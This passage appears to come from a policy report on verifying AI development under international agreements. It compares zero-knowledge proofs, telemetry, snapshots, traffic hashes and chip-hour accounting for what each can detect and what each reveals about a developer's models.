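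To make a proof, the operator writes the computation as a long list of equations. The verifier tests them with random challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common method called sumcheck, which tests a claim about a large sum in short rounds, each halving the problem. A sum of 2²⁸ terms, as many as the entries in a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, takes 28 rounds. Checking is therefore quick, but the operator has to process every intermediate value in a number format that AI chips handle poorly.

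*ZKTorch* (2025) extended such proofs to a wide range of models, including the language model Llama-2-7B. The table gives results from Xia and colleagues' survey for models of up to 31 billion parameters. The result for reading a prompt dates from 2024. The times aren't directly comparable because the tests used different settings.

| What the operator proves | Parameters | Proving time | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
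| Reading a 2,048-token prompt | 13 billion | 803 seconds | A100 |
| Generating one token | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds | H100 |
| One LoRA training step | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds | A100 |
| A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds | A100 |

The 0.019-second figure comes from a company's blog post and hasn't been peer-reviewed. If it's accurate, proofs of inference may soon be practical, but proofs of training are much further away. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds for a training step, though Xia and colleagues note that it doesn't state the size of the model. Both training results are for LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights.

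According to Xia and colleagues, proving a LoRA step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to the 60-day run in the earlier example, the proof would take about 164 years on the same 1,024 chips, or 60 days on about a million. Full training would probably be worse, since the proof would have to cover changes to all the weights, in a model 13 times as large as the largest in the LoRA tests.

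*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overhead by testing only the finished model. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses some text, then proves how well the model predicts that text. Proving takes the same time however long the training lasted. The reported proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model comes from separate tests of the main operations, and checking the proof takes less than half a second. Such a proof could support a rule about what a model can do, but it can't show how much computing power the developer used or whether the developer has a stronger model that it didn't submit.

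### Most proofs reveal the architecture

Most zero-knowledge systems hide a model's weights and intermediate results but not its architecture. Like earlier systems, *TeleSparse* (2025) assumes that the verifier knows the architecture, and Liang and colleagues assume the same. The verifier needs to know which equations the proof covers, and in these systems the sizes and order of the layers determine those equations. An operator that replaced telemetry with such a proof would reveal the exact layer sizes, which an observer of one-second power readings can only guess at.

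Some systems do hide the architecture. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs that conceal the structure of convolutional networks but warns that hiding the structure usually makes the proof more complex and rules out some shortcuts. An operator might also pad its model to a standard size. Padding the model from 96 layers and a width of 12,100 to 128 layers and a width of 16,384 would increase the weights in the proof from 169 billion to about 412 billion. The proof would take about 2.4 times as much work, on top of the existing slowdown.

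A trusted computer could instead check the proof and report only whether it was valid. But a verifier with access to one could have it repeat parts of the training, which would take far less computation than using a proof.

Faster checks can reveal more of a model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to all of a model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens a small sample, whereas a full proof for Llama-2-7B took 388 seconds in the same comparison. About half of the sample's 3.4 megabytes is real weights and the hashes that authenticate them. Several thousand checks of different weights would therefore disclose about as much data as the whole model contains.

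### Work that nobody declared

A valid proof about one training run gives no information about a second run on nearby chips, and the methods differ in how well they could reveal one.

| Method | What it hides from the verifier | Would it reveal undeclared training? |
|---|---|---|
| One-second telemetry | Layers and weights, but not always family or size | Yes, on monitored chips |
| Snapshots and transcripts | Architecture and weights, if the trusted computer is secure | Yes, on chips that take snapshots |
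| Traffic hashes | Contents of the traffic, but not its volume | Only if the results leave through the gateway |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Weights, but usually not architecture | No |

Snapshots do better than the other cryptographic methods because the firmware takes them whether or not the operator declares its work. However, Shavit found no simple way to distinguish training from other uses of the same chips, such as climate modelling, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt. Telemetry detectors developed since could help monitor those chips.

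A verifier could also combine the methods by accounting for all the available chip time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that a data centre keep a register of its work, let the verifier check parts of it, and show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. The operator declares 6.8 million hours of work, and the verifier confirms a sample on a trusted computer. At 40% utilisation, a secret run of 10²⁴ operations would take

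10²⁴ / (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 702,000 chip-hours.

The 400,000 unexplained hours aren't enough for that run. But the same gap the next month would bring them to 800,000, so the verifier has to keep a running total.

An operator could also exaggerate how long its declared work took. If it declared 7.2 million hours of work at 40% utilisation but achieved 50%, it would have about 1.4 million hours to spare, enough for two secret runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore lists estimating a workload's best achievable utilisation and expected power draw as an open research problem.

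Telemetry has a smaller role in this arrangement. The operator declares its chips' work in the committed record, and power readings help the verifier check that this work accounts for all the power used. Daily energy totals for the site might be enough, and they reveal much less about a model than one-second readings from each chip. They couldn't rule out a small secret run, though, because energy use per operation varies between workloads.

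Combining methods can also combine leaks. Suppose the traffic hashes show that each GPU generates 2,000 tokens a second, and power readings suggest that it performs about 100 trillion operations a second. Inference takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so the model would have roughly

100 × 10¹² / (2 × 2,000) = 25 billion active parameters.

This calculation ignores the computation used to process prompts, and the estimate of operations from power could be very inaccurate. Still, neither source alone would be enough to estimate the model's size, so a regulator could keep the two datasets separate or report both only as long-term totals.

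None of these methods would detect training on chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Shavit proposes an international register to track each chip from the factory to its owner, with random inspections to keep the register accurate. He counted fewer than two dozen factories able to make suitable chips in 2023, so governments could monitor new production fairly easily. Chips sold before the register began would be harder to find.
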